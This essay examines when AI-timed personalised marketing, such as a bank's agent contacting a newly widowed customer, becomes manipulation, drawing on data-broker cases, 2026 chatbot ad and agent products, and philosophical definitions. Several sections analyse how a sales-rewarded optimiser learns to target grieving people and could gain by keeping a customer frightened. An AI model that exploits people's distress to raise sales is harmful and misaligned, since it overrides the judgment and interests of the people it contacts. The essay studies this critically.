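# When AI-timed personalized outreach crosses from persuasion into manipulation

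## How AI-timed outreach works

AI-timed outreach is unrequested contact in which software uses personal data to choose whom to approach, when, and with what message. It grew out of direct mail. Companies have long posted nappy coupons to new parents and insurance offers to people who have just moved house, because a birth or a move changes what people need and disrupts their buying habits. Marketers use the term "life-event trigger" for an event, such as a death, birth, divorce or job loss, that prompts a message. The company may have a record of the event or may only be guessing that it happened.

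A person used to draw up the mailing list and write one letter for everybody on it. Software can now estimate which customers are likely to respond and on which day, and a language model can write each of them a different message and answer their replies. A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that can start contact, hold a conversation and pursue a goal, such as a sale, over time. The operator is the business that deploys the agent and writes its instructions, as distinct from the developer that trained the model.

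Plenty of this contact is welcome. New parents need a car seat, and someone who has just lost a job may be glad to hear that the bank will suspend mortgage payments. Such a message is persuasion when it works through reasons or appeals that the person can recognise and weigh. It is manipulation, on a rough definition that philosophers dispute, when it works by bypassing the person's judgment or exploiting weaknesses in it. But the event that creates the need often weakens the person's judgment too. A new widow, for example, has more financial decisions to make than she had a month ago and is probably less able to make them well.

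### From data to message

A bank is a good example because account activity reveals so much about a customer's life. The process starts with data the bank already holds, such as card payments, salary and pension credits, logins, phone calls and chat transcripts. The bank can add public records and data from brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal information.

Detection software then looks for changes. Two missed salary payments in a row suggest a lost job. A first payment to a nursery suggests a child. A payment to a funeral director, after which one of a joint account's two cards goes unused, suggests a death. The same methods can infer mood, since someone who checks her balance six times in a night is probably worried about money. The software outputs a score, and the system acts once the score passes some threshold.

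The next step is choosing when to contact the customer. A model trained on earlier campaigns estimates how the chance of a response varies with the hour, the weekday and the number of days since the event. The calculation does not require a concept of grief. If customers said yes more often in the second week after a funeral payment than in the tenth, the model will favour the second week.

A language model then drafts the message from the operator's instructions and the facts on file, and the system picks a channel. The channel can affect whether the recipient talks to anyone before answering. Someone who gets a letter can set it aside until their daughter visits at the weekend, while a chat message encourages a reply right away, before they have consulted anyone.

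Last, the system records whether the customer opened the message, bought something or complained, and adjusts. One common method, the bandit algorithm, sends most customers the version with the best record so far and uses a small share of messages to try alternatives. Over a few thousand messages, the system gradually shifts towards the combination of person, moment and wording that produces the most of what the operator counts as success.

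### How the company knows

How the company learned of the event matters. The customer may have reported it herself. In the United Kingdom, for instance, the Death Notification Service lets a family tell several banks about a death at once. A widow who uses it knows that the bank knows, and the information is almost always right. But she gave it so that the bank would deal with her husband's accounts, and a sales message uses it for a purpose she didn't intend.

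A company may infer from a customer's behaviour that her husband has died, even though she told nobody. Mentioning the death in a message reveals that the company has been watching her, while leaving it out conceals why she was contacted. The inference can also be wrong, and for rare events it often is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a bank has a million customers, of whom 500 lost a spouse in the past fortnight. Its detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm for only one in a thousand of the rest. It would correctly flag 450 customers and wrongly flag about 1,000, so more than two thirds of the condolences would go to people who had not recently lost a spouse.

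People also disclose distress in chats. A widow who tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she hasn't slept since the funeral has revealed the event, her state of mind and very often what she fears. A payment record shows that a funeral took place, but not that she is frightened of running out of money, which a seller of retirement income would like to know. She was probably looking for help when she wrote the message, so using it to sell her something would be far from her purpose.

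### Uplift, and what the system is paid for

Marketers who time their messages well don't simply look for likely buyers. A customer halfway through an application form will probably buy whatever the company does, and a message to her is wasted. What they want is uplift, the rise in the chance that a person buys because of the contact:

Uplift(x) = P(buys | contacted, x) − P(buys | not contacted, x)

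P is a probability, and x is everything the company knows about the person. Companies can't both message and not message the same customer, so they estimate uplift by experiment. They withhold the message from a random group and compare its purchases with those of similar people who received it.

Suppose a company can contact either 10,000 calm customers or 10,000 distressed ones. For simplicity, assume none of them would buy without being contacted.

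| | Calm customers | Distressed customers |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sales | 200 | 400 |
| Uplift | 2 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Buyers who later regret it | 10% | 60% |
| Regretted sales | 20 | 240 |
| Unregretted sales | 180 | 160 |

A system rewarded for sales targets distressed customers, who produce 400 sales compared with 200 from calm customers. If it is rewarded only for sales that customers don't regret, it targets calm customers, who produce 180 of those sales compared with 160 from distressed customers. The change in targeting comes from the reward alone, since the data, model and messages are the same.

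The system can end up targeting people in distress without anyone intending to exploit them. The marketing director asked for more sales, and the engineers built a model that predicts uplift. The model may have no variable for distress, only late-night logins and a funeral payment that happen to correlate with high response rates. Whether distress actually doubles sales or raises regret is an empirical question. The example only requires that it sometimes might, because a system that learns from responses will find such a pattern wherever one exists. The system records a sale within minutes, but a widow may take a year to realize she bought the wrong thing, and by then the system has learned from many thousands of faster signals.

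Rewarding only unregretted sales does not always stop the system from targeting distressed buyers. If 50% of them regretted the purchase instead of 60%, they would yield 200 unregretted sales, and the system would go back to choosing them because the 200 regretted sales would not count against it. Subtracting a penalty for each regretted sale would reverse that choice, in this case once the penalty exceeded one ninth of the value of an unregretted sale. But somebody has to set the penalty, and the operator has a commercial reason to set it low.

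### The practice before chatbots

Companies were doing much of this well before language models could write the letters. The best-known case is Target, an American retail chain. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, studied the purchases of women who had shared their due dates through the store's baby registry. Pole found about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain mineral supplements, that together let him give each shopper a pregnancy score and a rough due date. Target could then time coupons to the stage of the pregnancy.

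Duhigg's article is famous for its story of a father who complained about baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter and later learned that she was pregnant. The story is poor evidence that Target's predictions were accurate because, as the economist Tim Harford pointed out in *Big data: are we making a big mistake?* (2014), nobody hears about the women who got the coupons and weren't pregnant. The article also reports that Target worried customers would find the coupons creepy, so it printed them beside offers for things like lawn mowers to make the baby products look randomly chosen. The company expected the outreach to work better if women didn't realise it was targeted.

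Data brokers sell the data that this outreach relies on. Lists of new parents and new movers are common, and some lists are more intrusive. *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (US Senate Commerce Committee staff, 2013) found brokers selling groupings of poor households under names like "Rural and Barely Making It". It also quoted marketing material for a product from the credit bureau Experian that helped sellers find people who make little use of banks, a group the material said included widows. In January 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported that an Illinois man whose daughter had died in a car crash the year before had received a letter from the office-supply chain OfficeMax with "Daughter Killed in Car Crash" printed under his name. OfficeMax blamed a list it had rented from another company. Nobody has shown that anyone meant to use her death to sell to him, but some company had recorded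 it.

Evidence on mood is more contested. In May 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page document in which two Facebook executives told one of Australia's largest banks that the company could tell from posts and photos when young people, some still at school, felt "stressed", "defeated" or "worthless". Facebook replied that the report was misleading. It said that it offered no tool for targeting people by emotional state, that the analysis used anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target ads. The company conceded that the research had bypassed its usual review. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at the company, told the US Senate in 2025 that Facebook had let advertisers reach teenagers at low moments, which the company also denied. The document is good evidence that Facebook staff expected a bank to be interested in teenagers' moods, but it remains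 disputed whether any teenager was shown an ad because of their mood.

Gloo, an American technology company that works with churches, is harder to judge because it openly looked for people in crisis but could argue that it was directing them to help. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal profile relayed by MinistryWatch, Gloo worked with more than 30,000 churches, about a tenth of US congregations, and held data on about 245 million Americans. Its software searched for signs of stress, divorce, depression, substance abuse or grief, showed people with those signs web pages offering help, and put those who responded in touch with churches, recovery centres and community organisations. According to Fox Business' *Churches look for new members, with help from personal online data*, Gloo promised in its marketing material to predict who might have a troubled marriage or a propensity for drug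 addiction. After the Journal began asking questions, Gloo said it had stopped using mental-health data.

The churches reasoned that people in a personal crisis are the most open to an approach. This claim about uplift supports arguments both for and against this outreach. One woman whom MinistryWatch mentions first came to her local church through a grief support group, and she may have been glad of it. In a statement that The Christian Post reprinted, Gloo said, "We believe this is the right thing to do." But anyone else who buys the data can also use it to reach grieving people when they are most open.

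### Chats and agents in 2026

Since then, people have begun telling AI systems a great deal about themselves, and some of what they share shapes the advertising they see. Consumer AI products have also begun to start conversations with users.

On 16 December 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, traced the change through Instagram's privacy policy, and TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* noted that users could not opt out. Meta excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to iGeeksBlog's *Meta Will Use Your AI Chats To Sell Ads*. It also promised not to use chats about health, religion, politics, philosophical beliefs, race or ethnicity,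 sexual orientation or belonging to a trade union, according to afaqs!'s *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users*. The list does not cover chats about a lost job or an overdue loan, or about a dead husband unless Meta treats grief as a health matter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice, objecting among other things that Meta had told users by email, with only a brief notice.

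OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users. A language model infers what the user wants over several turns of the conversation, and advertisers then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that the ads appear on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and that the system uses the current conversation but not past chats or stored memories.

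That restriction keeps a long history out of the auction, but it does little about timing, because a person who asks what a funeral costs reveals the event in the current conversation. Her protection then depends on which ads OpenAI allows beside which topics. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, those rules changed four times between March and August 2026 and now allow some health and finance ads. OpenAI is also expanding the feedback step. In October, its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced broader tools for measuring what an ad achieves.

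In all these cases the user opened the conversation, but new personal agents sometimes open it themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, assistants that keep working after the user closes the app. On 2 December it extended them from the costlier Pro plan to Plus subscribers worldwide, including those in the European Economic Area and the UK. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a Dot may notice a rise in the internet bill and look for a better deal, or see that a television has dropped in price since its owner bought it and start a refund request once the owner approves. Plus subscribers in the US can also approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings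 its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

Meta's equivalent is Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". It launched in September for adults in the US, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. On 7 December, Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its EU launch. Muse can read a user's email, pay with a user's card and make unprompted suggestions. In one of Meta's promotional images, it offers to order Halloween costumes. Muse has no ads, and Meta says that it keeps conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. For now, this is a policy that Meta could change, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. A later version is due to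 prevent Meta itself from seeing into the user's workspace.

Dots and Muse are supposed to work for the people they write to, unlike a seller's agent. But EPIC's *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* warns that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, and that no such duty comes with the product. A Dot can also work for a seller. In one of OpenAI's own examples, it looks for sales leads for its owner's small business. Businesses are also getting agents that talk to customers directly. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, describes a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an ad. A seller's agent that started the conversation itself would only need to combine abilities that companies already offer.

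### A widow and four messages

Suppose that a bank runs such an agent. One of its customers shares an account with her husband. His card falls silent, a payment goes out to a funeral director, and the agent infers, correctly, that he died eight days ago. She has not told the bank. The agent can send her one of four messages:

- A: On the eighth day, it tells her of a survivor's pension that she is entitled to claim. The bank earns nothing from this.
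- B: On the eighth day, it offers her an annuity, a contract that turns a lump sum into an income for life and that is usually hard to undo. It applies no pressure.
- C: On the eighth day, it offers her the same annuity, tells her that the offer ends in 48 hours, and mentions that she is on her own now.
- D: Six months later, it sends her message B, word for word.

Every statement in these messages is true, so any manipulation in them doesn't come from lying. The bank really will withdraw the offer in message C after 48 hours, and the annuity is an ordinary one at an ordinary price, sensible for some widows and a mistake for others. A and B are based on the same inference and arrive on the same day, but the bank stands to gain only from B. C adds a deadline and a remark about her being alone. D is the same as B except for the date.

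Most people will think A is fine and C is not, and will be less sure about B and D. A system rewarded for sales has no such intuitions. It would stop sending A, which sells nothing, and would start sending C if C outsold B, even if no one at the bank had thought of mentioning that she was alone.

The main EU law on such selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, or UCPD, which forbids misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers before, during and after a transaction. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with the *Digital Fairness Act* (European Commission, 2026), or DFA, a regulation that would keep the directive's substance, apply directly in every member state and add rules for digital selling. An earlier Commission review had named targeting that takes advantage of consumers' vulnerabilities as a key problem, according to the law firm Lewis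 Silkin (2025). The new rules would extend to AI agents acting on people's behalf (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The DFA is not yet law, and under the proposal it would apply twelve months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Under the UCPD, much depends on whether a practice affects a transactional decision, which is any decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or use a product, including a decision to do nothing. The EU's Court of Justice held in Trento Sviluppo (2013) that the term covers even the decision to enter a shop, so a widow who taps a link to see an annuity quote may already have made one.

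## What separates manipulation from persuasion

All four of the bank's messages are meant to change what the widow does with her money, without forcing her or lying to her. Philosophers usually look for manipulation among influences that are neither rational persuasion nor coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable choice. But many innocent influences also fit that description. A road-safety film full of wrecked cars gives most drivers no new information, and a clean shirt at a job interview is poor evidence of how the applicant will look on an ordinary workday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that few people would call either one manipulative.

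Saying that manipulation bypasses reason also doesn't help much. Taken literally, that describes subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as films portray them, and almost nothing else. People can still reason when someone guilt-trips them or sends them a letter about annuities.

### Three definitions

The most common definition of manipulation in discussions of digital marketing requires secrecy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Secrecy matters because a customer who knows that a salesman is flattering her can discount the flattery.

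People often manipulate each other openly, which is a problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent who gives in knows exactly why. Defenders of the view can reply that if the parent could have held out, he simply acted on a bad reason, and if he couldn't, the teenager coerced him. But it seems a strain to call nagging for a phone coercion.

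AI-timed outreach also makes it hard to say what must be hidden for a message to count as manipulation. The widow who opens message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day, can see that the bank wants to sell her something, but not that software picked the day. In research on chatbots, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Message B would not meet that definition, because the bank's objective is obvious. It may well count as manipulation for Susser and colleagues, who ask whether the influence itself is hidden, not only its purpose.

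Senders shouldn't have to explain every mechanism they use. A health ministry that prints a diseased lung on a cigarette packet needn't explain how fear works, because smokers know roughly why the picture is there. We can sensibly call an influence hidden when it violates assumptions that people normally rely on. For example, a customer who gets an annuity offer probably assumes that everybody her age got one.

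In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that to manipulate someone is to lead her astray. He treats her beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and the ones she attends to should be relevant. Her desires should fit what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from the setting he thinks is right for her. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill of the layoffs at work that she is anxious about, hoping that the anxiety will make her give way. What he says may be true, but it is irrelevant to the decision.

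Noggle's account handles emotion well. A campaigner who describes starving children isn't manipulating you if she is trying to make you feel as much as she thinks you should. But if everything depends on the influencer's own view, a sincere influencer never counts as a manipulator. Noggle considers this objection using the example of an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion and believes in it. He accepts that such a person no more manipulates than a sincere flat-earther lies. His position is consistent, but it implies that marketers who sincerely believe every widow needs an annuity could never manipulate a widow into buying one.

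Noggle's account has a second difficulty, which is specific to timing. His manipulator moves a person's psychological levers, whereas the bank that sends message B picks a day when they have already moved. It isn't even clear that they have moved to the wrong settings, since grief is the fitting emotion eight days after a husband's death.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) proposes that an effort to influence a person's choice is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees. For example, officials might warn people that skipping some precaution will triple their risk of dying of heart disease, when the risk would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein thinks this wording is mildly manipulative even though the statement is true, but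 perhaps justified if it saves enough lives.

Sunstein's definition depends almost entirely on the word "sufficiently", which he deliberately leaves open. It doesn't settle how much reflection is enough for buying an annuity, or whether a seller owes the buyer more help reflecting in a week when she is less able to do so. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he later writes that manipulation fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective choice. That wording may suit the widow's case better, because a bank can send her a message that appeals to her judgment and still fail to respect that judgment by picking the day when it is weakest.

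Shakespeare's Iago is a difficult case for Sunstein because Othello, whom he manipulates, does deliberate. Othello demands proof, broods over a handkerchief and reasons his way to murder. Sunstein can answer that a man who reasons from planted evidence never had a fair chance to decide. But then the manipulation is wrong because it is unfair, and how much Othello reflects has little to do with it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that manipulators typically use a person's ability to respond to reasons against her.

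### When nobody meant it

Sunstein insists that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator, and Noggle's account also requires one. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. They propose describing a system along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on a definition of manipulation.

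A system has an incentive to change a person if the change would raise the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues make this precise with a diagram in which arrows run from the system's decision, through facts about the world, to its reward. The system has an incentive to control a fact if some path runs from the decision through that fact to the reward. For the bank's agent, the relevant path is:

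message → widow buys → reward

So the agent has an incentive to change whether she buys. Her grief is in a different place on the diagram, because it affects both the agent's choice of day and her answer:

grief → choice of day

grief → widow buys

The message does not affect her grief, so a system that only chooses when to send it gains from knowing who is sad but not from making anyone sadder. An agent that talked to her for several weeks could affect her mood, and if frightened customers buy more, it would gain by keeping her frightened. Carroll and colleagues warn more generally that systems which optimise over long periods have more opportunities to manipulate.

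Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Suppose the bank's bandit algorithm tries message C, which includes a deadline and a remark about the widow being on her own, on fifty customers chosen at random as part of its exploration. Its use of the message on those customers is accidental. If the message sells and the system keeps choosing it for people whose spouses have just died, "accident" no longer describes that choice well. Carroll and colleagues concede, though, that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

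Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It tends to accompany manipulation, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that it is only a proxy and sometimes misleads. Harm is even harder to judge. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. By that standard, the answer to whether the annuity harmed the widow could change depending on whether she dies at 74 or 96.

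High scores on several axes don't prove manipulation either. Software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises has a strong incentive to change what the pupil believes, does so systematically, and works in ways that no pupil understands. But it has to change the pupil's beliefs to be useful, and the pupil may have asked for it.

### Coercion, deception and exploitation

Carroll and colleagues, following the philosopher Allen Wood, define coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one while leaving her judgment intact. A robber who says "your money or your life" relies on the victim to reason correctly. None of the bank's messages is coercive in this sense. The 48-hour deadline in message C stops the widow from buying next month on the same terms, but she can still choose not to buy.

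To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something you think is false. You can do this with true statements, as when someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The bank would be using Message C to deceive the widow in this way if it expected her to conclude, wrongly, that she won't find a similar annuity next month.

Of the concepts related to manipulation, exploitation is the most relevant here, because it can happen in the open and can even leave the victim better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation separates harmful exploitation from the mutually beneficial kind. For example, a driver stuck in a snowdrift at midnight pays the only tow truck for miles ten times the usual rate. Nobody has tricked him, and he would much rather pay than freeze. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer (1996) considered such bargains wrong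 when the terms are unfair, judging fairness roughly by what a competitive market would charge. *Exploitation* (Wood 1995) focuses instead on the use of the person, defining exploitation as using someone by taking advantage of a vulnerability, which people think shameful to do and degrading to suffer. Wood adds that exploitation is not wrong by definition.

The annuity has an ordinary price, so even message C exploits nobody by Wertheimer's test. By Wood's test, the message clearly can exploit someone. Wood's version fits AI-timed outreach better because a widow who buys an annuity she didn't need has reason to complain, even if she paid a fair price.

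Wertheimer also raised a puzzle that favors the bank. The bank is free to ignore the widow, so if the annuity would leave her better off than no offer would, how can offering it be worse than saying nothing? The puzzle assumes that she would be better off. A buyer's agreement is normally decent evidence of that, but the complaint here is that the widow's agreement this week is weak evidence.

### What timing adds

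Change Noggle's example slightly. Jack never mentions the layoffs. He waits for the evening when Jill comes home with a rumour about her department, and then he raises the holidays. He has brought up nothing irrelevant and caused no anxiety, yet it still seems a manipulative thing to do. The reasoning behind that reaction, applied to a sender of messages, goes something like this:

1. The sender chose the moment because the recipient's judgment is weaker then.
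2. The message works because of that weakness.
3. The recipient would not endorse that way of influencing her.
4. So the influence is manipulative, even if every word of it is true.

The sender will deny having chosen the moment for that reason, and bad moments are also moments of real need. A widow may have lost her husband's pension and received his life insurance in the same fortnight, and she has to do something about both. Message A arrives on the eighth day because she may need the survivor's pension, and the bank could offer the same explanation for message B. Response rates alone can't show whether the timing served her need or exploited her weakened judgment, since both would raise them. The product is a better guide. A pension claim may have a deadline, but the annuity will still be on sale in the spring, so need alone is a weak reason for writing on the eighth day. It would also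 be insulting to assume that no widow can think straight, since some have run the household accounts for forty years.

If an optimiser picked the day, perhaps no one intended to exploit the customer's weakened judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem. One is to drop the requirement of intent. Another is to keep it and say that algorithms don't manipulate, or do so only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk's approach seems more promising. He argues that a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. Marcia Baron similarly argues that it is enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about the means. The bank let a system that learns from sales choose the day, and didn't check whether it had learned to pick out grieving customers. So it is fairer to charge the bank with carelessness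 about weakened judgment than with a plan to exploit it. That carelessness is enough for the argument, provided that the bank could have checked.

Whether the message works because of the weakness is a causal claim, and an experiment could test it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank picks 2,000 recent widows and divides them at random. It sends half of them message B on the eighth day and the other half message D, the same text, at six months. Forty of the first thousand buy, and 25 of the second. About 15 of the 40 early sales then seem to depend on the date:

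40 − 25 = 15, or 37.5% of the early sales

Poor judgment may not explain all 15 sales, since a few of the women who waited may have bought from a rival in the meantime or moved in with a daughter. Even if grief explains all 15, nobody can tell which of the 40 sales they are. The same message, sent on the same day, would have served some widows and exploited others, which is a reason to judge the bank's policy of sending it rather than each sale.

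The claim that she would not endorse the influence is harder to judge than it looks, because people differ in what they would assent to. Carroll and colleagues hold that if a person is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it, she is being persuaded, not manipulated. But one widow wants every financial question settled by the end of the month, and another doesn't want to hear from a bank for a year. The same woman may also answer differently before her husband's death, a week after it and a year later. Sunstein's mark of manipulation, a justified sense of betrayal afterwards, depends on the last of these answers, and by then she may have convinced herself that she is content with what she bought.

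Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms ask people how they want to be influenced, and later whether they approve of the resulting change. They admit that platforms have a conflict of interest here. Still, a bank that can infer a death from a payment to a funeral director can also record whether a customer wants sales messages after a death. Without an answer, the bank can only guess, and it will tend to guess in favour of the sale.

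The step from the three premises to the conclusion has a gap. Suppose the bank writes, "We are contacting you this week because recently bereaved customers are more likely to buy." Every premise may still hold, since she may be exhausted, buy because of it, and resent it later. But the influence is no longer hidden, so for Susser and colleagues it is not manipulation. Something still seems wrong with the message. The premises directly establish exploitation, in Wood's sense of using someone by taking advantage of her vulnerability. To establish manipulation, one has to add that the bank concealed its method or left her too little room to think.

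### The four messages compared

The definitions agree about the easy cases and come apart on message B.

| | A: pension notice, day 8 | B: annuity, day 8 | C: annuity with deadline, day 8 | D: annuity, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Yes, if she can't tell why it came that day | Yes, because of the timing | Probably not |
| Leading someone away from an ideal | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
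| Too little engagement of reflection | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Exploitation as use of a vulnerability | No | Yes, if weaker judgment produces the sales | Yes | Probably not |
| Exploitation as an unfair price | No | No | No | No |

Message A conceals as much as message B because both are based on the same inference. The widow may find message A creepy and may have a complaint about privacy. But the message doesn't rely on any weakness in her judgment, and she would be just as glad of the pension in a calmer month.

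Message C is bad on nearly every account, though for different reasons. Susser and colleagues would object to the hidden choice of day rather than to the deadline or the remark about being alone, which she can read for herself. Noggle would object mainly to the remark, because it makes her loneliness too prominent in a decision about income. But he would have to say that a sender who sincerely thought loneliness was relevant to the purchase was not manipulating her.

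For message B, the answer depends on what she assumes about why it came and how many such sales would still happen after a wait, and the text of the message contains neither fact. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that make a case more or less typical, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and departing from what people expect in the situation. Message B has these features to some degree, so he could call it somewhat manipulative. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition than to find the feature that provoked the charge, which in message B is the date, and ask whether that feature is a problem.

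### Two practical tests

One way to test the timing of a message is to ask whether the sender would be willing to tell the recipient why it was sent that day. For message A, a decent bank could do so, though awkwardly: "Your account suggests that your husband may have died, and if so, you may be able to claim a pension." For message B, the real reason is that customers buy more in the second week, and no bank would print that. It would say instead that she may need an income, which is true but omits the sales pattern behind the timing. The test therefore works only if the sender has to give the actual reason the day was chosen. If an optimiser chose it, someone may have to find out what that reason was.

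Shameless senders pass this test. A payday lender that advertises "Short of money before Friday?" has said why it is writing now. Gloo's churches could also have told people, "We're getting in touch because you seem to be in trouble." The test detects concealment, so it fits the hidden-influence view, but it misses exploitation that is done openly.

The other test is whether the customer would still accept the offer after a delay. Messages B and D illustrate it. If the widow would buy the annuity just as readily six months later, sending the message on the eighth day did little except save her some time. If she wouldn't, the sale probably depended on what she was going through that week. The test doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own motives, and a company could run it on groups of customers as an audit.

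The delay test, which is whether the person would still accept the offer later, gives the wrong answer when the need itself expires. A family that accepts a loan for a funeral in March would turn it down in September, even if their judgment hasn't changed. The test can also fail in the other direction, because grief varies in length and some widows will be no more able to choose at six months than they were at eight days. But for a product that a widow could equally well buy later, the delay test seems a better guide than the seller's willingness to explain themselves, which mostly reflects nerve. The delay test directly checks whether the sale depended on her state.

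### Weak moments at scale

A human insurance agent who read the death notices could have called on the widow in the same week, which raises the question of what, if anything, software has changed. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) builds on 1999 work by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued that companies will profit from predictable errors of judgment. Shops charge $9.99, for example, because people read the price as closer to nine dollars than ten. A company that declines to exploit such errors may lose out to a competitor that does.

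A $9.99 price works on everybody, but Calo argues that companies can now discover and even trigger a particular person's weaknesses, and can reach her at any hour without waiting for her to come into the shop. He begins with a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings. The study advised companies to concentrate on these "prime vulnerability moments" to sell beauty products. He then imagines a man who is trying not to snack between meals and gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when he is least likely to resist.

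Personalised messages are harder to scrutinise than older advertising that seeks receptive moments. Calo expects sceptics to object that all advertising seeks such moments, as umbrella sellers do when it rains. But rain makes people need umbrellas and doesn't make them worse at choosing one. Chocolate beside a supermarket till is a better example for the sceptics, because it relies on impulse. Yet everyone in the queue sees the same chocolate, so parents can complain about it and a rival shop can advertise a till without sweets. A widow who receives a message written for her alone has nobody to compare it with. The company may not know much more than she does about what others received. Carroll and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Lauren Willis that businesses which generate so many personalised versions may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

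The sceptics have a stronger case when they question how powerful such outreach is. Calo draws on research that treats willpower as a store that runs down over the day, but large replications have since largely failed to find that effect. In a 1997 study mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence and concluded that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising. But Calo's argument doesn't require the doughnut text to be irresistible. A system that compares thousands of messages needs only a few extra sales per thousand to learn which week to send them, and most of its customers will be people whose judgment was sound.

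*Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice* (Martin, 2022) argues for regulating firms that are in a position to manipulate people because they know their weaknesses and have access to their decisions. The regulation would aim to align these firms' interests with those of the people they target, and nobody would have to prove what went on in a particular widow's mind. But the proposal would cover a great many firms. Every bank, for example, has to learn that a customer has died in order to deal with the account, and can then write to the surviving spouse.

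Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, is more cautious. He thinks people have a moral right against manipulation, and compares some manipulators to thieves, but he worries that a general legal right would be too vague and broad. He would start by prohibiting the most egregious practices. Message C might be among them. Message B probably would not, unless someone could show that banks were selling widows annuities in the second week that the widows would have turned down in the sixth month.

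## What stress, grief and money trouble do to decisions

Showing that a bank profits from a widow's grief requires evidence that grief changes her decisions, that this change makes the bank's message sell better, and that she later regrets what she bought. People often treat these as one claim, but each can be true without the others. Grief might make people more cautious with their savings, in which case a message sent eight days after the death would sell fewer annuities than the same message sent months later. Grief might also raise sales to widows who needed an income and are still glad of the purchase ten years later.

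Most of the research concerns the first claim, which is the easiest to test. A psychologist can make volunteers sad or stressed and watch them choose, all in an afternoon. Testing whether distressed people respond more to marketing usually requires a seller's cooperation, and studying regret requires finding the buyers again months or years later.

### Sadness and bereavement

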